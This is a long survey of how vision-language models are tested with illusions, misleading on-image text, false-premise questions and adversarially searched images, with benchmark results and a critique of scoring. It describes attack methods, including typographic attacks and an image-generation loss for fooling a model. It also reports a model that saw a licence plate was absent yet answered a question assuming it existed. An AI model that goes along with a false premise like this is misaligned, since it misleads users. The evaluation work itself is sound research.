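| Haiku 5.5, thinking off | 13% | 71% | 0.55 |
| Haiku 5.5, thinking on | 3% | 81% | 0.77 |
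| Sonnet 5.5, thinking off | 0.4% | 89% | 0.81 |
| Sonnet 5.5, thinking on | 0.6% | 87% | 0.85 |

The models gave no fewer illusion answers when told that the figure was an illusion, what kind it was, or what it was called. Among the questions about appearance, only the warning reduced these answers, and it worked best with thinking on.

The high shares in the third column partly reflect the prompt. If someone says that two lines are equal and then asks which looks longer "even so", it is natural to pick one. D corrects for this and separates the models clearly. With thinking on, 85% of Sonnet's side answers matched the illusion (95% confidence interval 74% to 96%). For Haiku without thinking, the share was close to 50%, so its choice of side had little to do with the drawing. The effect was weaker for the yes/no illusions, with a mean Δ of 0.33 for Sonnet with thinking.

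Results varied widely between illusions. For the Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus figures, whenever Sonnet named a side, its answer followed the inducing elements. After the models had been told the truth, the Jastrow figure and the vertical-horizontal illusion did not reliably push answers in either direction in any setting. Watanabe's criterion requires a confidence interval that excludes chance. By that criterion, Sonnet with thinking showed an effect that depended on the drawing for 16 of the 25 illusions, and Haiku without thinking showed one for six.

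The models gave the illusion answer for five figures even when the illusion had been removed. In the Kanizsa triangle, three notched discs create the appearance of a triangle that isn't drawn. In the control, the notches face outwards and no triangle appears, yet the models reported one in 90% to 100% of their answers. They also called the Fraser figure a spiral when its twist was missing, and said that control versions of two motion illusions, the Ouchi pattern and the Pinna-Brelstaff rings, moved or shimmered. All four settings said that the control for the fifth figure, a still picture called the "rotating snakes" that seems to turn, was rotating. However, Sonnet with thinking also named the direction in which the pattern should seem to turn (D = 0.99 with the neutral question), whereas Haiku chose one direction regardless. Without control images, these answers would all have counted as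 evidence that the models experience the illusions.

With the false fact in the prompt, 81% to 87% of answers that named a side on illusion images chose the illusion side, contradicting the prompt. On control images, Sonnet named the side in the prompt about 84% of the time, so the illusion seems to override a statement that Sonnet would otherwise accept. The same conclusion doesn't follow for Haiku without thinking, because it tended to name the side opposite the one in the prompt even on control images. The false fact always favoured the side opposite the illusion, so this tendency alone would have pushed Haiku's answers towards the illusion.

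### Do the models see the illusion, or know how people describe it?

Watanabe argues that the results may involve more than memory of famous pictures, because the drawings were new and the answers switched sides when the inducing elements did. People also still see an illusion after being told the truth about it. But Watanabe adds that the models may only have learned how people describe such figures, and that the data cannot distinguish this from a human-like effect.

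Learned descriptions of the illusions could explain most of the pattern. A model that has read that the line with outward-pointing fins looks longer, and can see which line has them, will pick the side the illusion predicts in any new drawing and change its answer when the fins are swapped. The reversed images rule out a preference for answering "top", but not this kind of knowledge. In a check before the main run, the models named the illusion and its "typical" answer in their summarized thinking before they replied. Haiku's answers followed the drawings much more closely with thinking on, which is easier to explain if it was working out what a person would see.

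The near-perfect answers about physical fact have a similar weakness. The normal and reversed figures never contained a real difference, so "same" was always the right answer to a question about which line was longer. A model could have answered correctly by remembering that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal. The real 10% differences, which three of the four settings detected at least 99% of the time, appeared only in control images, which lacked the inducing elements. GPT-5 also often detected differences without those elements, but missed nearly all of them when the elements were present. Adding figures with both inducing elements and a real difference would show whether the newer models measure the lines or remember the illusion.

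Watanabe tested two models from one developer and collected no human answers, so it is unknown how strongly people would see the effect in these particular drawings.

### "Looks longer" and "is longer"

Asking which line is longer and asking which line looks longer have different correct answers. For the ordinary Müller-Lyer figure, a model that says "the top line is longer" has hallucinated, because the lines are equal. "The top line looks longer" fairly describes what people see, and nothing in the image contradicts it, so counting it as a hallucination would penalise a model for answering the second question. In the control image, the lines are equal and also look equal. Claiming that they are unequal, or that the Kanizsa control contains a triangle, is an error under either question.

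A model's hallucination rate can depend heavily on whether the question is about physical fact or appearance, and on how the test scores the answers. Sonnet 5.5 with thinking would have a rate of 0.6% if the question were about physical fact, and 87% if it were about appearance and the test counted every illusion answer as false. Ullman avoided this problem by scoring answers about real illusions on whether they were human-like, not on whether they were accurate. A reply counted as human-like if it reported the effect or said that there was an illusion.

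In IllusionVQA, people and models received different instructions. Shahgir and colleagues told their human raters to choose the option that reflects how things "truly are", not how they appear. In the basic prompt, they told models only to select the correct option. GPT-4o answered 45.65% of the questions about size correctly with that prompt, and 93.47% after seeing four worked examples, one of them about size. That example probably showed GPT-4o which kind of answer counted as correct, rather than teaching it to compare sizes. People scored 63.04% on the same questions, but outscoring them here isn't evidence that a model's vision is more human-like.

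Instructions meant to make a model look more closely can also change how it interprets the question. Sun, Li and colleagues told models to ignore prior knowledge and rely on "direct visual perception". On illusions of size, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 1.98% to 65.95% on altered figures but fell from 98.35% to 14.05% on originals. They conclude that the model switches between memory and visual analysis. It may also have interpreted the instruction as asking how the figure looks, in which case "different" is a reasonable answer to the original. It still got every plain pair of equal shapes right, so it wasn't answering "different" every time.

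A prompt can even include a rule for the answer. In *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached 90.48% with Claude Opus 4.6 for the DataCV contest. For one Müller-Lyer variant, they told it to answer "not equal" only if the difference was "truly dramatic". For the Ebbinghaus figure, they removed the outer circles and laid one central circle over the other, so that any difference in size would appear as a ring. This is a good way to get the right answer, but the score measures Claude and the preparation together, and Claude never had to judge the Ebbinghaus circles with the illusion in place.

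## Adding misleading text to the picture or a false premise to the question

In the tests described so far, the deception lies in what the picture shows. Test builders can also put it into words, and they do so in three ways that papers often pool:

- They write something false inside the picture. One photo shows a clock next to a sticky note that reads "taxi", and the model has to say which of the two the photo depicts.
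- They ask a question that takes something absent for granted, such as "What color is the cat in the image?" when there is no cat.
- They add accompanying text that misdescribes the picture, for instance a passage about zebras grazing among giraffes, sent with a photo that shows giraffes but no zebras.

The correct response is different in each case. The model should name the clock whatever the note says, and it should point out that there is no cat. With the giraffes, it has to decide whether the passage or the photo is better evidence.

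### Words inside the picture

A misleading sticky note can fool only a model that can read. Models that read well are vulnerable because text in ordinary pictures usually agrees with its surroundings, so reading it is a good shortcut. Qi, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *When Text Hijacks Vision* that on-screen text in the usual test videos matches the scene, so a high score can't show whether a model understood the scene or read the text.

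The clock example comes from *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025). Nine people photographed objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. This produced 1,162 photos, covering 660 different objects and 206 words or phrases. In the control images, a patch in the note's colour covers the word. A third version adds the same word back digitally. The question offers two answers, the object and the written word.

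| Model | Correct, word covered | Correct, handwritten word | Correct, digital word |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.48% | 96.82% | 94.58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.31% | 91.13% | 90.28% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 98.97% | 84.85% | 85.11% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.88% | 58.00% | 55.42% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.14% | 52.02% | 64.80% |

The near-perfect control scores show that the word caused most of the errors. Handwritten and digital words had the same effect on about 81% of photos on average, so test builders can usually add the text by computer. However, Gemma's scores for the two differ by almost 13 points.

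Part of the weakness comes from the image encoder. When tested alone, the encoder used in the LLaVA models matched the photo to the object rather than the word only 33.85% of the time. The 34B version of LLaVA still reached 84.85%, which suggests that the encoder's output contains enough information to identify the object and that a larger language model uses it better.

Results also depend on the answer format. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) had 40 models name the objects in SCAM's photos freely, and defined a model's reliance on text as its error rate with the misleading word minus its error rate on the control. Reliance measured with digitally pasted words predicted the damage done by real notes fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.74, where 1 means the same order). Reliance measured with yes/no questions about other photos did not predict the models' order on free naming (−0.02). A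 model that is rarely misled by written words in a yes/no test may therefore still be misled when it has to name the object.

Following the text is also more reasonable in some tasks than in others. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) added misleading text to street scenes and asked which country they showed. The text dominated the answer in 37.7% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8% for GPT-4o mini. Street signs are normally good evidence of the country, whereas a note reading "taxi" is poor evidence that a clock is a taxi. But the models usually missed the conflict even when asked about it. Gemini flagged 35.2% of the altered scenes and GPT-4o mini flagged 13.9%.

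A model could do well on all these tests by distrusting every piece of text. To catch this, Qi and colleagues included videos with matching text in their test, VisualTextTrap. Its 6,057 samples also include videos with contradictory text and videos with no text. They graded each contradiction from 1 (a loose association) to 5 (a direct reversal). One measure averages these grades over the videos where the model chose the answer given in the text. A low average means even weak contradictions mislead the model, but it doesn't show how often the model is misled.

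### Reading the word that ought to be there

In a related test, the printed text is the correct answer, but the model replaces it with something more plausible. Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, changed "MOTEL" on a sign to "MMOTEL", and models still read "MOTEL". The language model has learned from text that is mostly real words, so its prior favours real words. This error is almost the opposite of the sticky-note error, and a model that read every letter exactly would avoid it but could still call the clock a taxi.

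Their test, TextHalu-Bench, has 1,730 samples and favours isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare strings. GPT-4o scored 45.3 on F1, a measure that penalises both wrong and missed text, while people scored 96.8. Qwen2.5-VL, with only 3 billion parameters, scored 48.3. Many samples also have faint, partly hidden or oddly shaped letters, so these scores don't show how often models substituted a plausible word. *When VLMs Trust Context* (2026) makes the same criticism of the research in general, because comparing a transcript with the correct string can't distinguish a substitution from any other misreading. A bias rate would solve this problem by counting the plausible wrong word separately.

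### Questions about things that aren't there

The question about the cat comes from *How Easy is It to Fool Your Multimodal LLMs?* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). LLaVA-1.5 correctly answered that the picture contained no cat when asked directly, but described a cat when asked what colour the cat was. The team's test, MAD-Bench, has 1,000 misleading questions. Of these, 778 concern objects that are not in the picture, and the rest misstate a count, an attribute, the scene or text in the picture. The team avoided questions that begin with "Is" or "Are" because the best models already handled false claims in that form.

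On MAD-Bench, GPT-4V scored 82.82% and GPT-4o 82.35%, but Gemini Pro scored 45.36% and Ferret, a model trained to locate objects, only 3.85%. Qian and colleagues suggest that Ferret tries to find whatever the prompt mentions. When they added a paragraph telling models to check the question against the image, the accuracy of MiniCPM-Llama3-v2.5, an open model, rose from 18.69% to 82.25%. But every question in MAD-Bench is misleading, so a model that objected to all of them would score 100%. Some of the improvement may come from objecting more readily rather than checking better.

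HaloQuest guards against this by including questions that do have an answer. In 2024, Wang, Bingham and colleagues, in *HaloQuest*, collected 7,748 questions about real and generated pictures, 608 of them for testing, in three categories:

| Category | Example | Test questions | LLaVA 13B | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | Whether a man's earrings are gold or silver, when he wears none | 304 | 2.3% | 68.5% | 80.4% |
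| Insufficient context | The name of a city that nothing in the picture identifies | 121 | 2.5% | 80.6% | 91.0% |
| Visually challenging | The last letter on a building's sign | 183 | 30.6% | 58.3% | 57.3% |

GPT-4o and Gemini answered only the questions about pictures without people, so their scores aren't directly comparable with LLaVA's. Each model's own scores can still be compared across question types. LLaVA did best on questions with a visible answer and almost never rejected a false premise, while GPT-4o and Gemini did worst on questions about visible details.

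Models answer HaloQuest in their own words, so a judge model, Gemini, grades the replies. It first extracts the main point of the reply and of the reference answers, then decides whether they agree. Gemini matched human graders on 95.3% of replies, compared with 93.4% when it had only a simple prompt. They disagreed more than average on GPT-4o's replies to questions with insufficient context. People marked 80.6% of those replies correct, while Gemini marked 68.7% correct.

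### Text that misdescribes the picture

The passage about zebras comes from PhD, a set of 102,564 yes/no questions by Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *PhD*. It has four modes:

- Base: a question about an everyday photo, with no added text.
- Inaccurate context: the same question after a passage that suggests the wrong answer without directly contradicting the photo. That zebras often graze beside giraffes may be true, but it doesn't put one in this photo.
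- Incorrect context: the same question after a passage that contradicts the photo.
- Counter-common-sense: a question about a generated picture of something strange, such as a car with square wheels, with no added text.

Half of the questions in each mode have "yes" as the correct answer. The score, called the PhD Index, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on the two halves:

PhD Index = 2 × Y × N / (Y + N)

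Here Y is accuracy on the questions whose answer is "yes", and N is accuracy on the others. A model that scores 90% on Y and 10% on N has an ordinary accuracy of 50% but an index of 0.18. The index therefore penalises models that tend to answer "yes" whatever the picture shows.

LLaVA-1.5 with a 13B language model scored 0.422 in the base mode, 0.099 with inaccurate context and 0.019 with incorrect context. It scored 0.542 on the strange pictures, so a single contradictory passage did far more harm than a conflict with common sense. The prompt instructed models to follow the image if it disagreed with the passage, so relying on the passage went against the instructions.

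Without such an instruction, a model isn't always wrong to trust the text. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) argues that a model should trust a clear document over a barely visible image, but shouldn't reject a clear image just because a document asserts the opposite. It also points out that a model may give the text's answer because it is biased toward that answer, whichever source contains it. Swapping the subjects of the image and text tests this. A model that answers "zebra" both for a giraffe photo with text about zebras and for a zebra photo with text about giraffes isn't consistently following either source.

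TruthfulVQA combines false statements with leading questions. *The Mirage of Multimodality* (Ji, Fang and colleagues, 2025) pairs 5,000 mostly misleading pictures with questions at three levels, and five annotators reviewed each item. Level 1 questions are about something plainly visible, such as the number of people. Level 2 questions add a misleading cue, as in a question about how far the sun is from a person's foot. Level 3 questions build an argument on false premises. In one example, the premise is that horses are as intelligent as five-year-old children, and the question is whether they can now play the accordion sitting down.

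Mean accuracy across more than 50 models was 81.85% at level 1, 55.37% at level 2 and 44.96% at level 3. Ji and colleagues attribute the decline to misleading context. But the three levels ask about different things, and judging a distance is harder than counting people even when nothing is misleading, so the decline reflects both the wording and the harder task.

### Did the model fail to see, or go along with the user?

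Vo and colleagues object that many earlier tests, including HallusionBench and PhD's strange pictures, put a biased statement in the question. One example is "Is the mouse smaller than the cat?", asked about a picture in which the mouse is larger. When a model gets this wrong, it is unclear whether the picture or the prompt misled it. The problem is worse when the question presupposes something false, such as asking what colour the cat is when the picture has no cat. A model that names a colour may have detected that there is no cat but deferred to a user who seems sure there is one. The same objection applies to Sun, Tu and colleagues' PriVE-Bench, because its prompts state the prior.

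Real users ask misleading questions too, usually by mistake. In *Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models*, Seth, Manocha and Agarwal (2024) asked models to locate the pneumonia in chest X-rays of people who didn't have it. One reply placed an infection in the lower right lung. That answer is dangerous whether the model misread the X-ray or accepted the question's false premise. Loaded questions can therefore measure how safe a chatbot is to use, but not, on their own, how well it reads images.

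A tester can separate the two causes by asking about the same image twice, once neutrally and once with the false premise. If the model wrongly reports the object both times, it has probably misread the picture or relied on a prior. If it reports the object only when the question assumes the object is there, the false premise caused the error.

*PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using 258 photos, with four questions per photo. For every photo, a model picked a visible object and a similar one that was absent, such as a newspaper and a magazine. The scores are averages over 15 sets of results, because ten models were tested without reasoning and five of them were tested again with it.

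| Question about a photo with a newspaper | Right response | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Is the newspaper in the image? | Yes | 97.36% |
| Is the magazine in the image? | No | 77.78% |
| Where is the television? (an unrelated absent object) | There is none | 72.76% |
| Is the magazine in the upper or the lower half? | There is none | 43.51% |

Accuracy fell by 34 points when the question took the magazine for granted. The best model, Qwen3.5-Plus, dropped only from 79.84% to 74.81%, while Gemma-3-4B dropped from 62.79% to 1.94%. In the five models tested with and without reasoning, reasoning lowered mean accuracy on the loaded magazine-type question from 60.93% to 40.16%. More than two thirds of the reasoning models' errors on that question concerned objects they had correctly rejected when asked neutrally, so inability to see the difference can't explain most of these errors.

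In some of these errors, the model simply defers to the question. When asked whether a licence plate was to the left or right of a street sign, Qwen3.5-Plus reasoned that there was no plate, added "But I have to answer the question", and chose "right". More often, according to a judge model's sorting of the reasoning, the models treated the real object as evidence for the absent one. In the newspaper example, this may be a charitable reading of the question, since a person might also answer "the lower half" after working out which object the user meant.

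Seed-2.0-Lite often said the object was absent and then gave the position of a substitute. Such replies are hard to grade. On the loaded question, Seed-2.0-Lite scored 68.60% with one judge model and 54.26% with a stricter one.

The two magazine questions also differ in form. The neutral one can be answered "no", while the loaded one offers only "upper" and "lower", so some of the 34 points may come from the missing option. Adding "or is there no magazine?" to the loaded question would test this. The test also needs location questions about objects that are in the picture, such as the newspaper, because a model that rejected every location question would currently get full marks on half of the items.

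## Searching for images that a particular model gets wrong

For the tests described so far, researchers decided in advance what ought to mislead a model, such as an extra leg or a false caption, and made pictures to match. Other researchers run a model on many candidate pictures, pick out the ones it gets wrong, and use those to find or make more. This can uncover errors that nobody would have thought to test for, but the scores depend partly on which model the search targeted.

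### Drawing new pictures from a description of the error

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, built a tool called VHTest and used it to make 1,200 items. These cover eight kinds of error, or "modes": existence, shape, colour, orientation, printed text, relative size, position and counting. The procedure has five steps:

1. Find pairs of photos that an image encoder confuses. The team searched COCO, a standard collection of labelled photos, for pairs that CLIP, the encoder in many VLMs, represents almost identically (a similarity of at least 0.9, where 1 is the maximum) but a second encoder, DINOv2, does not (at most 0.55).
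2. Write questions about the 200 pairs that CLIP rated most similar. The team wrote 100 questions per mode, and GPT-4V got 204 of the 800 wrong.
3. Describe the failures in words. GPT-4V received a picture, the question and the wrong answer, and had to explain the likely cause and how to produce more such cases. It then merged ten explanations into one description per mode.
4. Have the image generator DALL-E 3 draw new pictures from the description.
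5. Have a person write a question and the correct answer for each picture, and discard pictures that allow no clear answer.

The team graded the answers by hand and kept the items that GPT-4V got right. GPT-4V answered 38.3% correctly, LLaVA-1.5 22.9% and MiniGPT-v2 7.5%, so the items were even harder for models the search had not targeted. In a yes/no version, where guessing gives 50%, GPT-4V scored 61.1% and six other models scored between 51.3% and 55.8%.

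GPT-4V had made no mistakes on the first 100 shape questions, so the team wrote the shape description from invented errors. The model then scored 48.7% on the generated shape items. The description may have targeted a weakness that the COCO photos didn't expose, but crowded generated scenes may also be harder in general. In a comparison on counting, GPT-4V scored 30% on items derived from real failures and 70% on items derived from questions it had answered correctly. The difference could be due to chance, since each group had only ten items.

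### Placing objects against the scene's context

Wu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *AutoHallusion*, search for objects instead of pictures. They first ask a VLM, in text alone, which objects it would expect in a scene, and then edit the scene to conflict with the answer in one of three ways:

- They insert something out of place, such as a cooking pot in an office, and ask whether it is there.
- They insert one of two things that usually go together, such as a coffee maker without coffee beans, and ask about the missing one.
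- They remove something the scene suggests, such as the keyboard in front of a monitor, and ask whether it is there.

The team confirms failures in two ways. The first compares the answer with what the team inserted or removed, which goes wrong if the edit failed. The second looks for contradictions between answers to several questions about the same object. If a model answers both that a smartphone is present and that it is absent, one answer must be false whatever the picture shows. GPT-4V-Turbo graded the answers, and a manual inspection of successful cases found that it had graded 92.6% of the questions and answers correctly.

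Wu and colleagues report success rates of 97.7% on generated scenes and 98.7% on real photos. Each picture comes with several questions, and a single wrong answer seems to count as a success, so these rates don't measure the share of answers that were wrong. A model that independently got each question wrong 40% of the time would make at least one error on 92% of pictures if each had five questions. On the question set that the team later selected from these experiments, GPT-4V-Turbo answered 66.0% of questions correctly and Claude 3 answered 37.1%.

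A control condition shows how much the context matters. GPT-4V-Turbo was wrong about the presence of out-of-place objects in 62.0% of cases, compared with 50.5% for randomly chosen objects and 27.5% for objects that suited the scene. But the pasted objects filled only about 4% of the picture. When the team doubled the objects' width and height, the error rate for out-of-place objects fell from 62.0% to 43.5%, so in some cases the model had failed to make out a small object.

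The errors were also usually less common when one VLM chose the object and another answered the questions. Wu and colleagues suggest that models differ in which objects they treat as abnormal.

### Retrieving real photographs

A ptarmigan is a mountain bird, and the VLM PaliGemma reports seeing one in photos of bare mountainsides. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, found this error with an automatic search for real images in which a model sees an absent object. For each object, the search runs as follows:

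1. A language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without containing it.
2. In one version of DASH, these descriptions serve directly as search queries. In the other, an image generator draws each scene, and the program adjusts the drawing until the VLM is likely to report the object.
3. The program retrieves 20 similar images per query from ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images. It keeps those where the VLM answers "yes" to "Can you see a ptarmigan in this image?" but a separate object detector finds no ptarmigan.
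4. It retrieves 50 more images similar to each one it kept, tests them in the same way and groups the failures into clusters.

The adjustment in the second step minimises

L = −log p − log(1 − d)

where p is the VLM's probability of answering "yes" and d is the detector's confidence that the object is present. The first term falls as the VLM becomes more likely to say "yes". The second rises if the object starts to appear, which stops the generator from simply drawing a ptarmigan. This version found stranger errors, such as "leopards" in pictures of beads.

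DASH found more than 19,000 clusters containing about 950,000 images across 380 objects and three VLMs. People checked 3,800 of the images that DASH had found for PaliGemma using the adjusted drawings. The object was present in 5.2% and its presence was unclear in 7.8%, so about 87% were genuine failures.

The images misled other models at widely varying rates, averaging 11% for Llama 3.2, 18% for Qwen2-VL-72B and 60% for a research model built on CLIP. Replacing CLIP with another encoder reduced the research model's rate to 43%. Models that were fooled more often also tended to say "yes" more often when the object really was there, so part of the difference comes from a general tendency to say "yes".

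The targeted models no longer failed every time when the question was reworded. With 11 other wordings, the two LLaVA-NeXT models answered "yes" for about 80% of the images found by targeting them, and PaliGemma did so for 72% of its images. With a wording close to one from its training, PaliGemma answered "yes" for only 31%.

### How selection changes the scores

Suppose a team has 1,000 candidate images and keeps the 100 that model A gets wrong. Model B also gets 100 wrong, but only 40 of those are images that A gets wrong. Model C gets 200 wrong, including 50 of the 100 that A gets wrong.

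| Model | Correct on all 1,000 | Correct on the 100 kept | Apparent error rate | Real error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| B | 90% | 60% | 40% | 10% |
| C | 80% | 50% | 50% | 20% |

A scores 0% and comes last because the team kept only images it got wrong, although it is as good as B and makes half as many errors as C. If the team had selected with B instead, A would score 60% and B would score 0%. The kept images also inflate the error rates by a factor of ten for A, four for B and 2.5 for C, so no single correction can recover the real rates from the scores.

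Keeping only the images that model A is marked wrong on also raises the share of images with wrong labels. If 20 of the 1,000 candidates are mislabelled and A answers all 20 correctly, its answers don't match the labels, so all 20 count as errors and stay in the test. Mislabelled images then make up 20% of the 100 selected images, compared with 2% of the candidates.

DASH-B, a smaller benchmark made from DASH's results, shows how choosing images that fool particular models affects rankings. Augustin and colleagues kept images that had also fooled Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2. After two people confirmed that the object was absent from each, 1,341 images covering 70 objects remained, and the team added an equal number that did contain the object. Llama 3.2 had been the hardest to fool of the nine models in the transfer experiment, but it would score 0% on the images without the object. A LLaVA-NeXT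 model that had been fooled by 31% of DASH's images scores 37.0% on the same set. The team left Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2 out of the results because they had been used to select the images, and warned that scores for the three models used in the original search are also biased.

The most direct evidence comes from text-only tasks. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 language models in turn to filter out easy questions, then ranked all 18 on the questions that remained. A model typically fell several places in the ranking when it served as the filter, and never rose. Stronger filters also kept more questions on which human annotators had disagreed. Such questions may be hard, ambiguous or mislabelled.

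### What a search finds that random photographs miss

A random sample is a poor way to find rare errors. If a type of scene that misleads a model appears in one photo out of 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 photos has about a 90% chance of not including that type of scene. Yet a chatbot with millions of users would regularly receive photos of such scenes.

DASH's clusters show that many of these errors are systematic, since the model fails on dozens of similar images. For several examples, Augustin and colleagues looked up the most similar pictures in COCO and in Objects365, which has 1.7 million images, and none of them triggered the error in PaliGemma. A test built from those collections would probably have missed these errors.

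A test built by searching also stays difficult. PaliGemma 2, a newer model than those the search targeted, correctly rejected the absent object 97.3% of the time on POPE but 40.9% of the time on DASH-B. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) found that correcting POPE's labels did little to make it harder, and recommends using DASH-B alongside it. GPT-4o mini, the best model that Augustin and colleagues tested on DASH-B, scored 86.3% overall.

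Training a model on the images it gets wrong can also reduce its errors. Training PaliGemma on DASH images that were not in the benchmark raised its DASH-B accuracy by 11.6 points, but slightly reduced its performance on POPE, captioning and general questions.

A test built by searching for images that a model gets wrong supports the claim that the model has a particular weakness, and it can show whether a later version still has it. It doesn't measure how often users will encounter the error.

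### Making a searched test fairer

Selecting images with several models spreads the disadvantage among them. In the example above, A and B together fail on 160 images. If the team keeps all 160, both models score 37.5% and tie, as they should. Keeping only the 40 that both fail would give both 0%. Either way, a model that took no part in the selection still has an advantage, so the safest approach is to select with models that will not be ranked. Phang and colleagues suggest combining several filters, but note that this would not stop ambiguous questions from accumulating.

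Another remedy is to use the model's failures only to choose types of picture, then make new pictures of those types and keep every valid one, whether or not the model fails on it. VHTest works this way, which may be why GPT-4V could still come first on a test derived from its own errors. However, the score applies only to the chosen types of picture.

Reporting the discards lets readers estimate how common the errors are. If the team in the example reports that it kept 100 images out of 1,000, readers can work out A's error rate on the candidates. To estimate B's error rate, the team can run B on a random 100 of the 900 discarded images. B would get about 7 of those wrong, which implies 63 errors among all 900. Adding B's 40 errors on the kept images gives 103, close to the true total of 100.

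Some recent studies report such figures. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) makes small changes to pictures and questions until a model's answer changes. A changed answer isn't always an error, because the edit may have changed the correct answer. A judge model therefore first decides, without seeing the reply, whether the original answer still holds. The judge confirmed 81.7% of candidate failures, and people agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of the reported failures. For errors that appear only when both the picture and the question change, the team also checks that the model answers correctly when either change is made alone. The full set of checks rejected 22.5% of the candidates. *VLTest* found 112 to 250 such errors per 1,000 attempts on Qwen3-VL, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The search tries promising combinations first, so these figures too overstate how common the errors are.

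Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, use ordinary photos and train a second model to write questions that the target gets wrong. Before the question writer was trained, 83.7% of its questions were valid, and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B got 32.2% of the valid ones wrong, which gives a baseline for judging what the search adds. This failure rate is approximate, because people agreed with the automatic judge about wrong answers only 75% of the time.

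### Human-written and machine-generated items

Items written by people don't tie a test to one model, unless the writers were trying to defeat a particular model. Phang and colleagues also examined text questions that people had written to defeat the language model RoBERTa, which scored well below chance on them.

Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, compared human-written and machine-generated answers for testing programs that detect hallucinations in a VLM's answers. Their dataset, SHEEP, has 18,400 answers from five VLMs and 1,600 human-written answers in four languages, most of which contain a deliberate mistake about the picture. Annotators agreed with each other more about the human-written answers. Writers could also produce rare errors, such as misread text, on request, whereas a model used to find such errors in VLM answers raised many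 false alarms.

The team then had ten VLMs act as detectors. Their scores on human-written answers correlated with their scores on each VLM's answers at between 0.71 and 0.92, so human-written answers were a reasonable guide to which detectors were better. They were a less reliable guide to absolute performance: Gemma 3 assigned an accepted label to 66% of the human-written answers but to only 46% to 57% of the answers from the five VLMs. People in this study invented false answers, not deceptive pictures, so it remains untested whether VLMs would rank in the same order on human-designed pictures as on pictures found by a search.

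## Scoring yes/no and multiple-choice answers

A program can mark answers to yes/no and multiple-choice questions, because each question has one right answer. But the same answers can produce very different scores, depending on how researchers group them and how they treat guesses.

### POPE: is the object in the picture?

The most widely used yes/no test is POPE, short for Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, took 500 photographs from COCO and wrote six questions about each, such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Three of the six ask about objects that are in the photo and three about objects that are not. The team chose the absent objects in three ways, which gives three sets of 3,000 questions:

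- Random: any objects that are not in the photo.
- Popular: the objects that appear most often in the whole collection but not in this photo.
- Adversarial: the objects that most often appear together with those in the photo, for instance skis when the photo shows a snowboard.

The adversarial set most resembles a test with deceptive images, because the scene suggests something that isn't there. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models in the original study, scored 88.73% on the random set, 81.37% on the popular set and 74.37% on the adversarial set.

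POPE scores usually come as five numbers. A "yes" is a true positive (TP) if the object is present and a false positive (FP) if it is absent. A "no" is a true negative (TN) if the object is absent and a false negative (FN) if it is present.

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all answers
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of "yes" answers that are right
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of present objects that the model reports
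- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
- Yes-rate = (TP + FP) / all answers

Suppose a test has 50 questions about present objects and 50 about absent ones. Model A answers "yes" to 45 of the first group and 20 of the second, so TP = 45, FP = 20, FN = 5 and TN = 30. Its accuracy is 75/100, its precision 45/65, its recall 45/50 and its yes-rate 65/100. The table also includes a model that answers "yes" less often and two whose answers don't depend on the picture.

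| Model | "Yes" when present | "Yes" when absent | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Yes-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 75% | 69.2% | 90% | 78.3% | 65% |
| B | 30 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 75% | 85.7% | 60% | 70.6% | 35% |
| Always "yes" | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 66.7% | 100% |
| Coin toss | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Li and colleagues' main measure, F1, is an odd choice for a hallucination test because it gives no credit for a correct "no". As a result, model A's F1 is almost eight points higher than model B's, even though A answers "yes" about four times as many absent objects. A model that always answers "yes" also gets a higher F1 than one that guesses at random. On the PhD Index, which combines accuracy on the "yes" and "no" questions, A and B would score the same, and the model that always answers "yes" would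 score zero.

MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to every question in POPE's popular and adversarial sets and got an F1 of 66.67%. Li and colleagues argue that POPE is stable because LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.67% and 68.65% under four wordings of the question. But LLaVA answered "yes" to at least 95% of the questions in the main experiment, and a model that answers "yes" that often will score close to 66.67% with any wording.

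Papers seldom print the most direct measure of hallucination, which is the share of questions about absent objects that a model answers "yes". When half of the questions are about present objects, readers can calculate this share by doubling the yes-rate and subtracting the recall. For InstructBLIP, it is 16% on the random set, 31% on the popular set and 45% on the adversarial set. The model's recall hardly changed across the three sets, so nearly all of its fall in accuracy came from wrongly answering "yes" more often.

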